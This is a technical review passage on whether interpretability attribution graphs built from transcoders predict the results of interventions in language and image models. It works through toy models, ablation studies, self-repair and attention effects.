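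The largest CLTs matched the original model slightly less well in direction than smaller ones did and made worse errors in magnitude, even though larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately.

### The same kind of test on an image generator

*DifFRACT* repeated the pairwise test outside language models, on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This model turns random noise into a picture in four steps, and the layers under study process the picture and the prompt in separate streams. Each graph explains the activation of one chosen feature in one stream, rather than the finished picture. The transcoders were per-layer.

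For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on the rest. They ablated these one at a time in the original model, each at its own position, and measured how the preactivations of the other 29 changed, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. They dropped pairs in which both the influence and the effect were practically zero, as happens when the measured feature comes before the ablated one.

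| Stream of the explained feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation | Lowest and highest | Mean Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 and 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 and 0.73 | 0.74 |

The figure for image features is close to the 0.72 for language models, and in one way it is stronger evidence. The researchers changed only the source's contribution and let the rest of the model run normally, so no patched range blocked later MLPs or forced agreement over three layers. Otherwise the two numbers are hard to compare, because the models, the transcoders and the choice of features all differ. Results also vary widely between graphs, so a researcher with a single graph can't tell from the average whether that graph predicts interventions well.

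The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and it gives great weight to extreme values. For example, if nine pairs have influences and effects scattered at random between 0 and 1, and a tenth has 100 for both, the Pearson correlation is almost 1. *DifFRACT* explains its results similarly. The few pairs with high influence fit a line well, but among pairs with low or middling influence, effects could differ by a factor of ten or more at the same predicted value. This scatter lowers the Spearman correlation, which counts all pairs equally.

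Neither correlation tests the size of an effect, because influence has no units and the effects are measured in units of preactivation. Like the language-model test, this one ignored signs.

The 86 explained features came from the study's case studies, so they aren't a random sample, though nobody selected the pairs within each graph for their results. The researchers later ran the test on two more image generators, with 80 graphs for each. The median Spearman correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium, compared with 0.69 for the image features of the first model. As the picture emerged from the noise, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1[dev] but fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium, so graphs don't seem to be generally more reliable at any particular stage of generation.

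Tracing more of the graph helped only a little. On 30 of the explained features, tripling the number of nodes whose inputs the researchers computed raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.69, while the pruned graphs doubled in size.

### Better reconstruction, no better prediction

The image generators provide little evidence that a graph predicts interventions better when its features account for more of the model's activity. Ablation results were more accurate for image features than for text features, even though other features supplied only 46% of the input to be explained in graphs of image features, compared with 84% in graphs of text features. Error nodes supplied another 30% in the graphs of image features.

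When the researchers replaced all the MLPs they had studied with transcoders, the results stayed closer to the original in SD3.5-medium (an average cosine similarity of 0.92) than in FLUX.1[schnell] (0.78), but SD3.5-medium's graphs predicted ablations less well. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways and SD3.5-medium's transcoders used far more features at a time. Together with the result for larger CLTs, though, it is a reason not to treat low reconstruction error as a substitute for interventions.

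The bulk tests also can't detect mechanisms that the transcoder has missed, because they only ablate the transcoder's features. Even if such a mechanism accounts for half of the model's computation on a prompt, the graph may still rank the links among the captured features correctly.

### Why supernode tests can succeed anyway

Ameisen and colleagues note that the poor match over many layers seems at odds with their successful experiments on acronyms, basketball and addition. Part of their explanation is that those experiments tested the graph much less strictly, mostly checking the direction of a whole supernode's effect. They conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a very coarse level but could still improve substantially in detail.

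Changing several features at once helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose that the graph predicts that ablating any one of six features will lower a logit by 1. Suppose that the true effects are scattered around this value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are independent and the effects add up, the results are:

| | Predicted drop | Typical error | Chance that the logit falls |
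|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1.5 (150%) | 75% |
| All six together | 6 | 3.7 (61%) | 95% |

A test of the supernode will nearly always succeed, even though the graph predicts the wrong direction for one feature in four and predicts effect sizes poorly. The test is still legitimate support for the claim that the six features together promote the answer, because that claim is true.

Errors that the features share don't cancel. If the transcoder attributes to all six features an effect that another part of the model produces, changing them together leaves the error just as large relative to the prediction. A supernode test can therefore still expose a mistake about the role of the whole group, which is usually the mistake a researcher most wants to find.

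Case studies follow the strongest links in a graph, and the results from *DifFRACT* suggest that graphs predict these links much better than the rest. A success rate from case studies would therefore overstate how well a graph predicts its many weaker links.

A graph can also predict the direction of a change correctly when the cosine similarity is low. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A similarity of 0.33, as in the fifth layer of the calculation above, means the graph predicts the whole state badly, but still about ten times better than chance by this measure. "DAG" can therefore become less likely, as predicted, while hundreds of other features change in ways that the graph doesn't show.

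The pairwise tests also set features to zero, while many of the case studies use much stronger interventions, so the correlations may not hold there. A bulk test at several intervention strengths, scored on signed effects and reported separately for each distance between layers, would show how far a graph's numbers can be trusted and where the graph is reliable only about which features affect which others.

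## Toy models with a known mechanism, and a disputed case in Gemma

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model, so researchers can test a graph's predictions but can't check the graph against that mechanism. A toy model is a network small enough for researchers to know every step of its computation, so they can check whether a transcoder has found the real steps and work out which interventions would reveal a mistake. The three-feature example assumed that a transcoder could match every MLP output and still misrepresent the model. Two toy models show that ordinary training can produce such transcoders.

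### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, started with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The first term passes on positive numbers and the second flips the sign of negative ones, so each output depends only on its own input. The training inputs contained random numbers between −1 and 1, interspersed with zeros. A transcoder trained on them learned almost exactly the two features per number that the formula suggests.

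Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Here λ sets how strongly the feature responds, and b sets its threshold. The feature detects p and then writes p, which nothing in the original layer does. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. It appears because the sparsity penalty favors handling p with this one feature over the three active features that the correct solution needs. The transcoder also adjusted its ordinary features for those three positions so that they stay off on p. Across many settings, the amount of memorization depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

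Some made-up numbers show what goes wrong. Let λ be 1 and b be 2, so that the feature's activation is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 when that is positive, and suppose that the ordinary features stay off near p. Now lower the first number slightly:

| First three inputs | Original layer's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.7, 1, 1) | (0.7, 1, 1) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |

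An attribution graph for p would show the first input contributing to all three outputs. A researcher can expose the mistake by lowering the first input and running the original layer. If the graph were right, the second and third outputs would fall, but they stay at 1.

Ablating the datapoint feature itself would not expose the error, because the ablation happens after the layer has computed its output. The researcher would subtract (1, 1, 1) from that output and get zeros, as the graph predicts. The change to the input should also be small, because further from p the transcoder's ordinary features may switch back on and hide the error.

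### Matching the slopes

The difference between the two rows of the table is a difference in slopes. A layer's Jacobian is the grid of all its slopes at one input, with an entry for how much each output changes per unit of each input. For the first three positions at p, the example gives:

```
Original layer     Transcoder
   1  0  0          1  1  1
   0  1  0          1  1  1
   0  0  1          1  1  1
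```

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two grids to the training objective. In this example the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating every slope of a large layer would take too much computation, so the method picks a random direction and compares how the layer's output and the transcoder's output change as the input moves along it. Each such move is in effect a tiny intervention on the layer's input, so the transcoder is trained to predict the effects of interventions as well as the layer's outputs.

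In Olah's experiment this removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the three positions remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can produce the right slopes with features that barely activate, by giving them large weights and very negative biases. Second, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be the wrong goal in a real model. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones from other things those neurons help to represent. A good transcoder should leave out the nine small components.

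For that reason, low scores in real models are hard to interpret. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP it imitates in Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder features that closely resemble a single neuron reached that score on their own, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match got worse as transcoders got larger. Nobody knows what score a faithful transcoder would get, but larger transcoders shouldn't score worse if they were getting closer to the real mechanism.

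### Two steps learned as one

The second toy model shows a mistake specific to cross-layer transcoders. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, wrote the weights of a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

An XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP has four neurons, two for each XOR:

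- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second MLP has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Suppose that a and c are true and b and d are false. Then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one XOR is true, the four values add up to 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one without disturbing the rest.

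Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP recovered the real mechanism, with features that read only e, f, g and h. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features at the second layer and used eight features at the first layer as a lookup table. Four of these detect the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each writes the intermediate values to the first MLP's output and the final answer to the second's. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false.

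A graph from this CLT would run straight from the inputs to the answer, with e and g as by-products that nothing reads. That would be right if the second MLP worked out the answer from a, b, c and d by itself. The two possibilities give different results only for some interventions. For the input above, and treating the CLT feature as the source of all of e, g and i:

| Intervention | i if the CLT is right | i in the original |
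|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the feature's contribution to both MLP outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Remove e before the second MLP reads it | 1 | 0 |

The second row is constrained patching over both layers, which can't fail because the researcher has overwritten i directly. The third row cuts the link between the layers. Without e, the second MLP computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer depends on a step the CLT skipped.

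Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test whenever a CLT shows several layers building up one feature together. If the layers really work in parallel, the answer should stay the same when the researcher cuts the connection between them. This connection is harder to cut in a language model because the intermediate values don't lie in separate directions. The nearest equivalent is to subtract a CLT feature only at its first layer, which distinguished the two cases in the earlier example of Texas passing through three MLPs.

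### Why training favours the shortcut

CLT training penalizes or limits the number of active features, but a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. When training only limits the number of active features, the additional decoder vectors add no penalty. Other versions, including that of Ameisen and colleagues, also penalize the length of the decoder vectors, but they first join a feature's vectors for all layers into one long vector. If N vectors each have length 1, the joined vector has length √N. One feature that writes to 16 layers therefore has a decoder length of 4, while 16 separate features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 16.

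As a remedy, Lange and colleagues proposed adding up the lengths separately, so that 16 decoder vectors count as 16, but they had not tried it. A reader who had done something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number at every layer. In Gemma-2 (2B), features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the positive contributions to the top answer in CLT graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contributions grew steadily with depth. Lange and colleagues say this evidence is indirect, because a CLT should shift some work to early layers even when it is right. Merging the repeated steps of the Copenhagen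 path, for instance, has this effect.

In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a model can spread a real feature over many neurons, so a poor match with any single neuron doesn't show that the feature is an artefact.

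The bias in CLT graphs is towards too few steps, so a graph that shows a direct lookup, with no intermediate step, deserves more doubt. The Dallas graph includes Texas as an intermediate step even though the training objective would have favoured leaving it out, so the bias gives little reason to doubt it.

### How much the Boolean model shows

A lookup table needs few features when there are only 16 possible inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT for a language model would need vastly more features to replace a general procedure with a lookup table, and might have to learn the real steps instead.

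One commenter wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and comparing their outputs would not distinguish them. The commenter replied that they would care about such a difference only if it caused wrong predictions.

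This disagreement is smaller than it looks once interventions are considered. Removing e puts the network in a state that none of the 16 inputs produces, and the CLT's prediction for that state is wrong. Similarly, two multiplication methods that agree on every input would respond differently if someone changed an intermediate result. So even a person who wants only correct predictions needs the right steps if the predictions have to cover interventions.

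A second commenter argued that one layer is enough to compute this function, so a one-layer CLT could be faithful. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, not just reproduce its outputs. Lange is clearly right about what the original network does, because removing e changes the answer.

### Two accounts of one word in a license

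In Gemma-2 (2B), the two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations of the same prediction, and there is no known mechanism to check them against. The MIT License, a common software license, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%.

In the per-layer graph, two supernodes at "or" produce this answer. One promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" or "build". On this account, the model applies its general grammar as usual, and some memorized knowledge of the license steers it to the right verb.

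The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and one that activates on the commas in the license's list of verbs. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are active nearly all the time. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense supernode. If the CLT graph is right, the model has simply memorized the license.

They tested the present-tense features in several ways:

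- **The license.** Steering two of the features at a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling".
- **An invented license.** The researchers wrote a new license with its own list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active, and steering them shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".
- **Other text.** The features activated where expected on 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts.

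These results favour the per-layer account. The steering was mild and changed the form of the verb but not which verb the model used, which general damage would be unlikely to do. The invented license matters most because the model can't have memorized it. If the same features play the same role there, a graph that treats them as part of a memorized license omits something more general.

The steering on the real license is weaker evidence than it first appears. The two features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last. The layer 25 feature can therefore affect the answer only directly, and the layer 22 feature has only three later MLPs to act through. Inverting features that promote present-tense verbs will make such verbs less likely whichever account is right. Even if the model had looked up "sell" as a single memorized item, the vector it wrote would have to favour "sell"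 over "selling", and removing the part of the vector that does this would have the same effect.

The accounts disagree about what activates these features, which the steering didn't test. According to the per-layer graph, the features get much of their input from the verbs earlier in the list. A researcher could suppress the tense of those verbs, leave the features for the license unchanged, and let the later layers respond. If the per-layer account is right, the present-tense features should become less active and "sell" should become less likely relative to its other forms. That drop should be much smaller if the model is reciting the license. This is the same kind of test as removing e in the Boolean model.

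Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case, and that the per-layer transcoders could be showing an intermediate step that the model doesn't have. The second commenter was unconvinced for another reason and suggested that the CLT had merely missed one feature on one prompt. Lange replied that the point was that CLTs miss such features, that the training objective encourages this, and that more case studies were under way.

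The graph could help distinguish a simple miss from a shortcut. If the CLT failed to learn the present-tense features, their contribution should appear in its late-layer error nodes. If it folded them into earlier features, those errors should be small and the earlier features should write the present-tense direction themselves. Only the second result would support the explanation based on the sparsity penalty.

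### Language models with partly known mechanisms

The mechanisms of a few language models are partly known. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain MLP neurons make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. Goodfire chose this task for its replication of circuit tracing because much of the computation happens in MLPs, which CLTs are meant to explain.

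Goodfire's replication reported no interventions, such as steering or ablation. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, drew a graph for the 1711 sentence, and took the features with the strongest edges to the most likely answers. It then calculated how much each feature would directly add to the logit of every possible end year, for about 100 starting years.

The features were relevant to the task but didn't work much like the neurons:

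| CLT feature | Starting years | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Top input to the answer "18" | Nearly all | Above about 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 6 to 14 only | About 10 to 30 |
| Single-year lookup | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low years, often the wrong answer |

The first feature would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The narrower features resemble entries in a lookup table, as the Boolean CLT's features did. They would look this way if the CLT had split a general comparison into special cases, but the evidence for that is limited. Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, while the earlier study combined many. Goodfire's calculation also omits any effect a feature has through other features. Ablating the single-year feature in GPT-2 itself, while letting later layers respond,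 would show whether the model's preference for years after 11 depends on that feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an ablation on a partly known mechanism. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. They found transcoder features that closely match these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This large effect is unsurprising given the match. But removing other features that wrote to the same part of the output had no strong effect, so the transcoder also contained features that looked relevant to addition but that the model hardly needed.

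In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead built a language model that is easier to check. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, which made most of the neurons easy to interpret. They then trained a transcoder with the same number of features and the same limit of 8 active at a time. It reproduced the MLP's output with an error of 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest feature's was 0.709, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so the transcoder may have recovered the most frequently active neurons well. Still, near-perfect reconstruction didn't ensure that the transcoder's features matched the model's real units, even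 with the right number of features and the right sparsity, which no one can know for an ordinary language model.

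## Why a graph and an intervention disagree

An intervention can contradict a graph for several reasons. The transcoder may have learned the wrong mechanism, the graph may leave out something that affects the result, or the researcher may have changed only part of what the graph describes. The mismatch can be a missing effect, an effect that the graph didn't predict, an effect in the wrong direction, or one of the wrong size, and each kind has its own usual causes.

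Before looking for causes of a disagreement, a researcher should check a few direct edges to rule out a programming mistake. The researcher should also make sure that the prediction is for the patching method used, because comparing a result from free propagation with a prediction for constrained patching would create a false mismatch.

### No effect because the supernode is incomplete

Suppressing a feature may do little because other features play the same role. To see how finely a transcoder can divide one role among features, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a CLT with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts, but in the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. A supernode that a researcher copies from one prompt to another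 may therefore miss the features that matter on the second.

A supernode can also include features that don't contribute. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on the same word when a model is asked for the color of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

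The two features have different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that affects the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects mainly to features for hex codes, which software uses to represent colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The second feature can therefore affect the model's answers, but the label "green" was too broad to show when.

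Each feature still needs testing, even when its connections are known. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature in ten such groups and scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1, where guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding the list of connections improved the score to 0.381.

To test whether a supernode is incomplete, a researcher can add related features by a fixed rule and repeat the intervention at the same mild strength. If missing features were the problem, the effect should grow by roughly the amount their edges predict. Adding unrelated features of similar size shouldn't produce the same increase.

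A substitution often removes the old answer without producing the predicted new one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports this as its most common result. Random sets of features removed the old answer about as often as features chosen by label, but they were much worse at producing the new one. On prompts about products, features chosen by label produced the target answer in 41.7% of pairs, compared with 7.6% for random features, after a search for the best strength in both cases.

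One likely explanation is that the injected features don't contain enough information to identify the new answer. A researcher can check this by copying the whole internal state from the donor prompt at the token and layer where the features were injected. If this produces the new answer, the injected supernode was probably missing something. If it doesn't, the model may be getting the information from another token or layer.

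### No effect because the transcoder missed something

Suppressing features leaves the reconstruction error in place, so whatever the transcoder missed still affects the answer. For example, suppressing the few features on the scrambled malware request might not stop the refusal, even if the request's words cause it.

A graph's error nodes give some warning that an intervention may disagree with it. Every path to the output starts at either a word of the prompt or an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues call the share of influence that starts at words the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes in the first graph and 63% in the second.

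To test whether an error node accounts for a missing effect, a researcher can subtract the error vector along with the supernode's contribution. If the predicted effect now appears, and subtracting a random vector of the same length instead doesn't produce it, the transcoder probably missed part of the mechanism. The test can't show what the missing part represents. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training the transcoder further on similar text, which could turn some of the error into features that researchers can label and test separately.

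### No effect because other components compensate

Researchers noticed self-repair before they had attribution graphs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, backup heads did much of the copying instead, and heads that normally suppress the name suppressed it less. In the same year, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, compensate for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of self-repair to normalization and part to a small set of neurons.

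A backup is hard to find in the unaltered model because removing a component that isn't doing anything changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, get around this by testing each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate alone and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate a chosen primary set, such as the name movers.
3. With the primary set still missing, ablate the candidate too and measure the further change.
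4. Subtract the first change from the second.

In symbols, if S is the primary set and u the candidate, the score is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where z₀ is the list of logits in the unaltered model and the other subscripts show what the researcher has ablated. E is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over the test inputs. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no change, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities alone. An idle backup gets a high score, while a head that is equally important before and after the ablation gets zero.

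GPT-2 Small was a good model for testing the method because earlier work had identified three name movers and eight backups in it. Ablating the name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads and measured how often a known backup came above a head that wasn't one:

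| Method of ranking | Score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method on the unaltered model | 0.665 |
| Effect measured only after ablating the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalization frozen | 0.983 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The poor result shows that the method found backups for the name movers in particular, not just heads that matter more in a damaged model.

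They then checked that the heads they had found were responsible for the repair. After ablating the name movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, which reduced the right name's lead by another 0.90 logits. Freezing the eight known backups instead reduced it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

Adding the eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete description of the circuit also made it more accurate. The difference between how the circuit and the full model responded to removing the name movers fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A simpler method reduced the difference to 0.18, but removing the heads it selected was less similar to removing the known backups than removing the top-ranked heads was.

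The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The selected heads completed the circuit better than random heads in eight other models, but they beat the next heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in only five.

Gong and colleagues tested heads, but the same comparison could work for transcoder features, with the suppressed supernode as the primary set. The candidates would have to include features that were inactive before the suppression. A simpler check is to freeze suspected backups at their original values. If the predicted effect then appears, self-repair was hiding it. Freezing every later component would also block the effects that the graph predicts.

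Backups are only one source of compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated the sources after ablating ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Known opposing heads supplied 0.32 of this by opposing the name less, which fits the account of self-repair as a weakening of opposition that was already there. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for most of the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it may include some reduced opposition as well as help from backups.

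In larger models, self-repair may also be a less convincing explanation for a missing effect. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct support from six Pythia models, the smallest (410 million parameters) made up for all of it, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38 logits. This result comes from a single task, so other mechanisms may scale differently.

### An unexpected effect through attention

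A feature can strongly affect an answer by changing where the model attends, but standard graphs leave out this effect. The Aunt Sally graph, for example, doesn't show what makes the model attend to "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this step. An attention head decides how much one token attends to another by computing a score from the residual streams at both positions. If each stream is a sum of feature contributions, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

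score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢᵀWkⱼ

Here qᵢ is the contribution of a feature at the attending token, kⱼ is the contribution of a feature at the token it attends to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. On the Aunt Sally prompt, important pairs involved features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles.

The researchers tested this by reducing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores, leaving the information the heads could copy unchanged. As they reduced these features, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and produced common names for aunts. Reducing the features everywhere could have removed "Sally" by damaging the copied information, so the restricted change is much better evidence that attention was responsible.

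The experiment required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the others reduced that number by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" instead. An experiment that leaves attention free can therefore reveal an effect missing from the graph, but this self-repair makes the effect look smaller.

Freezing attention can hide the most important step in answering a multiple-choice question. Asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The original graph attributes this mostly to the letter B in the question, which doesn't explain why the model chose B over the other letters. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that mark a correct answer. Activating them on option C made the model answer C, but with attention frozen, the answer didn't change.

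Suppose the attention scores are 2 for option B and 0 for each of the other two options, and B's score comes entirely from the "correct answer" features. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so B gets 79% and the others get 11% each. Moving the features to C gives C the 79%. With attention frozen, B keeps its 79% even after the move, so the features wrongly appear not to matter.

Kamath and colleagues found these features in the attention scores and confirmed their role by steering them there, reducing them on B and adding them to A or C. They also tested their earlier suspicion about antonyms by inhibiting features for "opposite" at the attending token in the French prompt. This reduced "grand" (big) and favored words close in meaning to "petit" (small).

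The same source features can have different effects when different heads carry their information. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, similar features on "banana" provide much of the evidence in both cases. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An edge that adds up all the heads would not show this difference.

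The simplest test is to repeat the intervention with attention frozen. If the unexpected effect disappears, the researcher can then change only the attention scores to find which heads and features are responsible. These scores don't fully explain an attention pattern, because a token can gain attention just because another token loses it.

Simpler attention would make the search easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. But the training changed the model, so graphs of the retrained model may not explain ordinary GPT-2. Another approach adds attention features to the graph, which Neuronpedia (2026) offers for Qwen3-1.7B.

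### An unexpected effect from a silent feature

Standard graphs include only active features, but a feature can matter because something is keeping it inactive. On the Michael Jordan question, for example, familiar-name features keep "can't answer" features inactive, so a standard graph leaves out both the "can't answer" features and their inhibition.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 by default and familiar-name features reduce this by 5. Its total input is −2, so it is inactive. Ablating the familiar-name features raises the total to 3, and the model may then decline to answer through a path that is not in the graph. Halving their strength instead gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is enough to activate the feature.

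The same inhibition can hide an expected effect, which may be why activating unknown-name features on the Jordan question didn't make the model decline. In the example above, an extra input of 1 would raise the total only from −2 to −1. Repeating the experiment with the familiar-name features suppressed would test this explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions and looking at features active on either prompt. When there is no suitable second prompt, they suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate. A researcher can record every feature that switches on after the intervention, then repeat the intervention while removing those features' contributions. If the unexpected effect disappears, it depended on those features.

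Collecting statistics over many prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers often discard connections between features that are never active together, since most of those connections have no effect in practice. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, those two will never be active together either, so this filter can remove the inhibition researchers need to find.

### An effect with the wrong sign

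A graph can give the wrong sign for a feature's total effect even when it gives the right sign for every path. Suppose a graph shows a feature raising a logit by 3 through one path and lowering it by 2 through another. Ablating the feature should then lower the logit by 1. But if the positive path really adds only 1.5, ablation raises the logit by 0.5.

A researcher can separate the two paths by ablating the source while holding the intermediate features on one path at their original values, then repeating the ablation with the other path held instead. If both effects have the predicted signs, the graph has the right structure but the wrong effect sizes. If either effect has the wrong sign, the mistake is more serious.

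Self-repair can also reverse an effect. In the smallest Pythia model, removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead raised that lead by about 0.05, because the rest of the model compensated by 0.55. The reversal is small and comes from interpolating between ablations, so it may not be exact. But it shows why a component's direct contribution doesn't determine even the direction of its total effect. Freezing the components that compensated would show whether they caused the reversal.

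### An effect of the wrong size

Normalization can change the size of an effect without changing any connection between features. Suppose that the residual stream is (8, 6), that a Texas feature supplies the whole 6, and that normalization divides by the vector's length, which is 10. An unrelated logit that equals the first number after normalization starts at 0.8. The graph uses the original divisor, so it predicts that changing Texas will leave this logit alone. The original model recalculates the divisor:

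| Steering factor on Texas | Residual stream | Length | Unrelated logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (8, 12) | 14.4 | 0.55 |
| 1 (no change) | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0 | (8, 0) | 8 | 1.00 |
| −1 | (8, −6) | 10 | 0.80 |
| −5 | (8, −30) | 31.0 | 0.26 |

In this example, ablation increases the unrelated logit, inversion leaves it unchanged, and very strong inversion reduces it by two thirds. Changing one feature in a real residual stream usually affects the stream's length much less, because the stream contains many other contributions. But a large steering factor can still weaken everything else in the model, including features that should stay steady.

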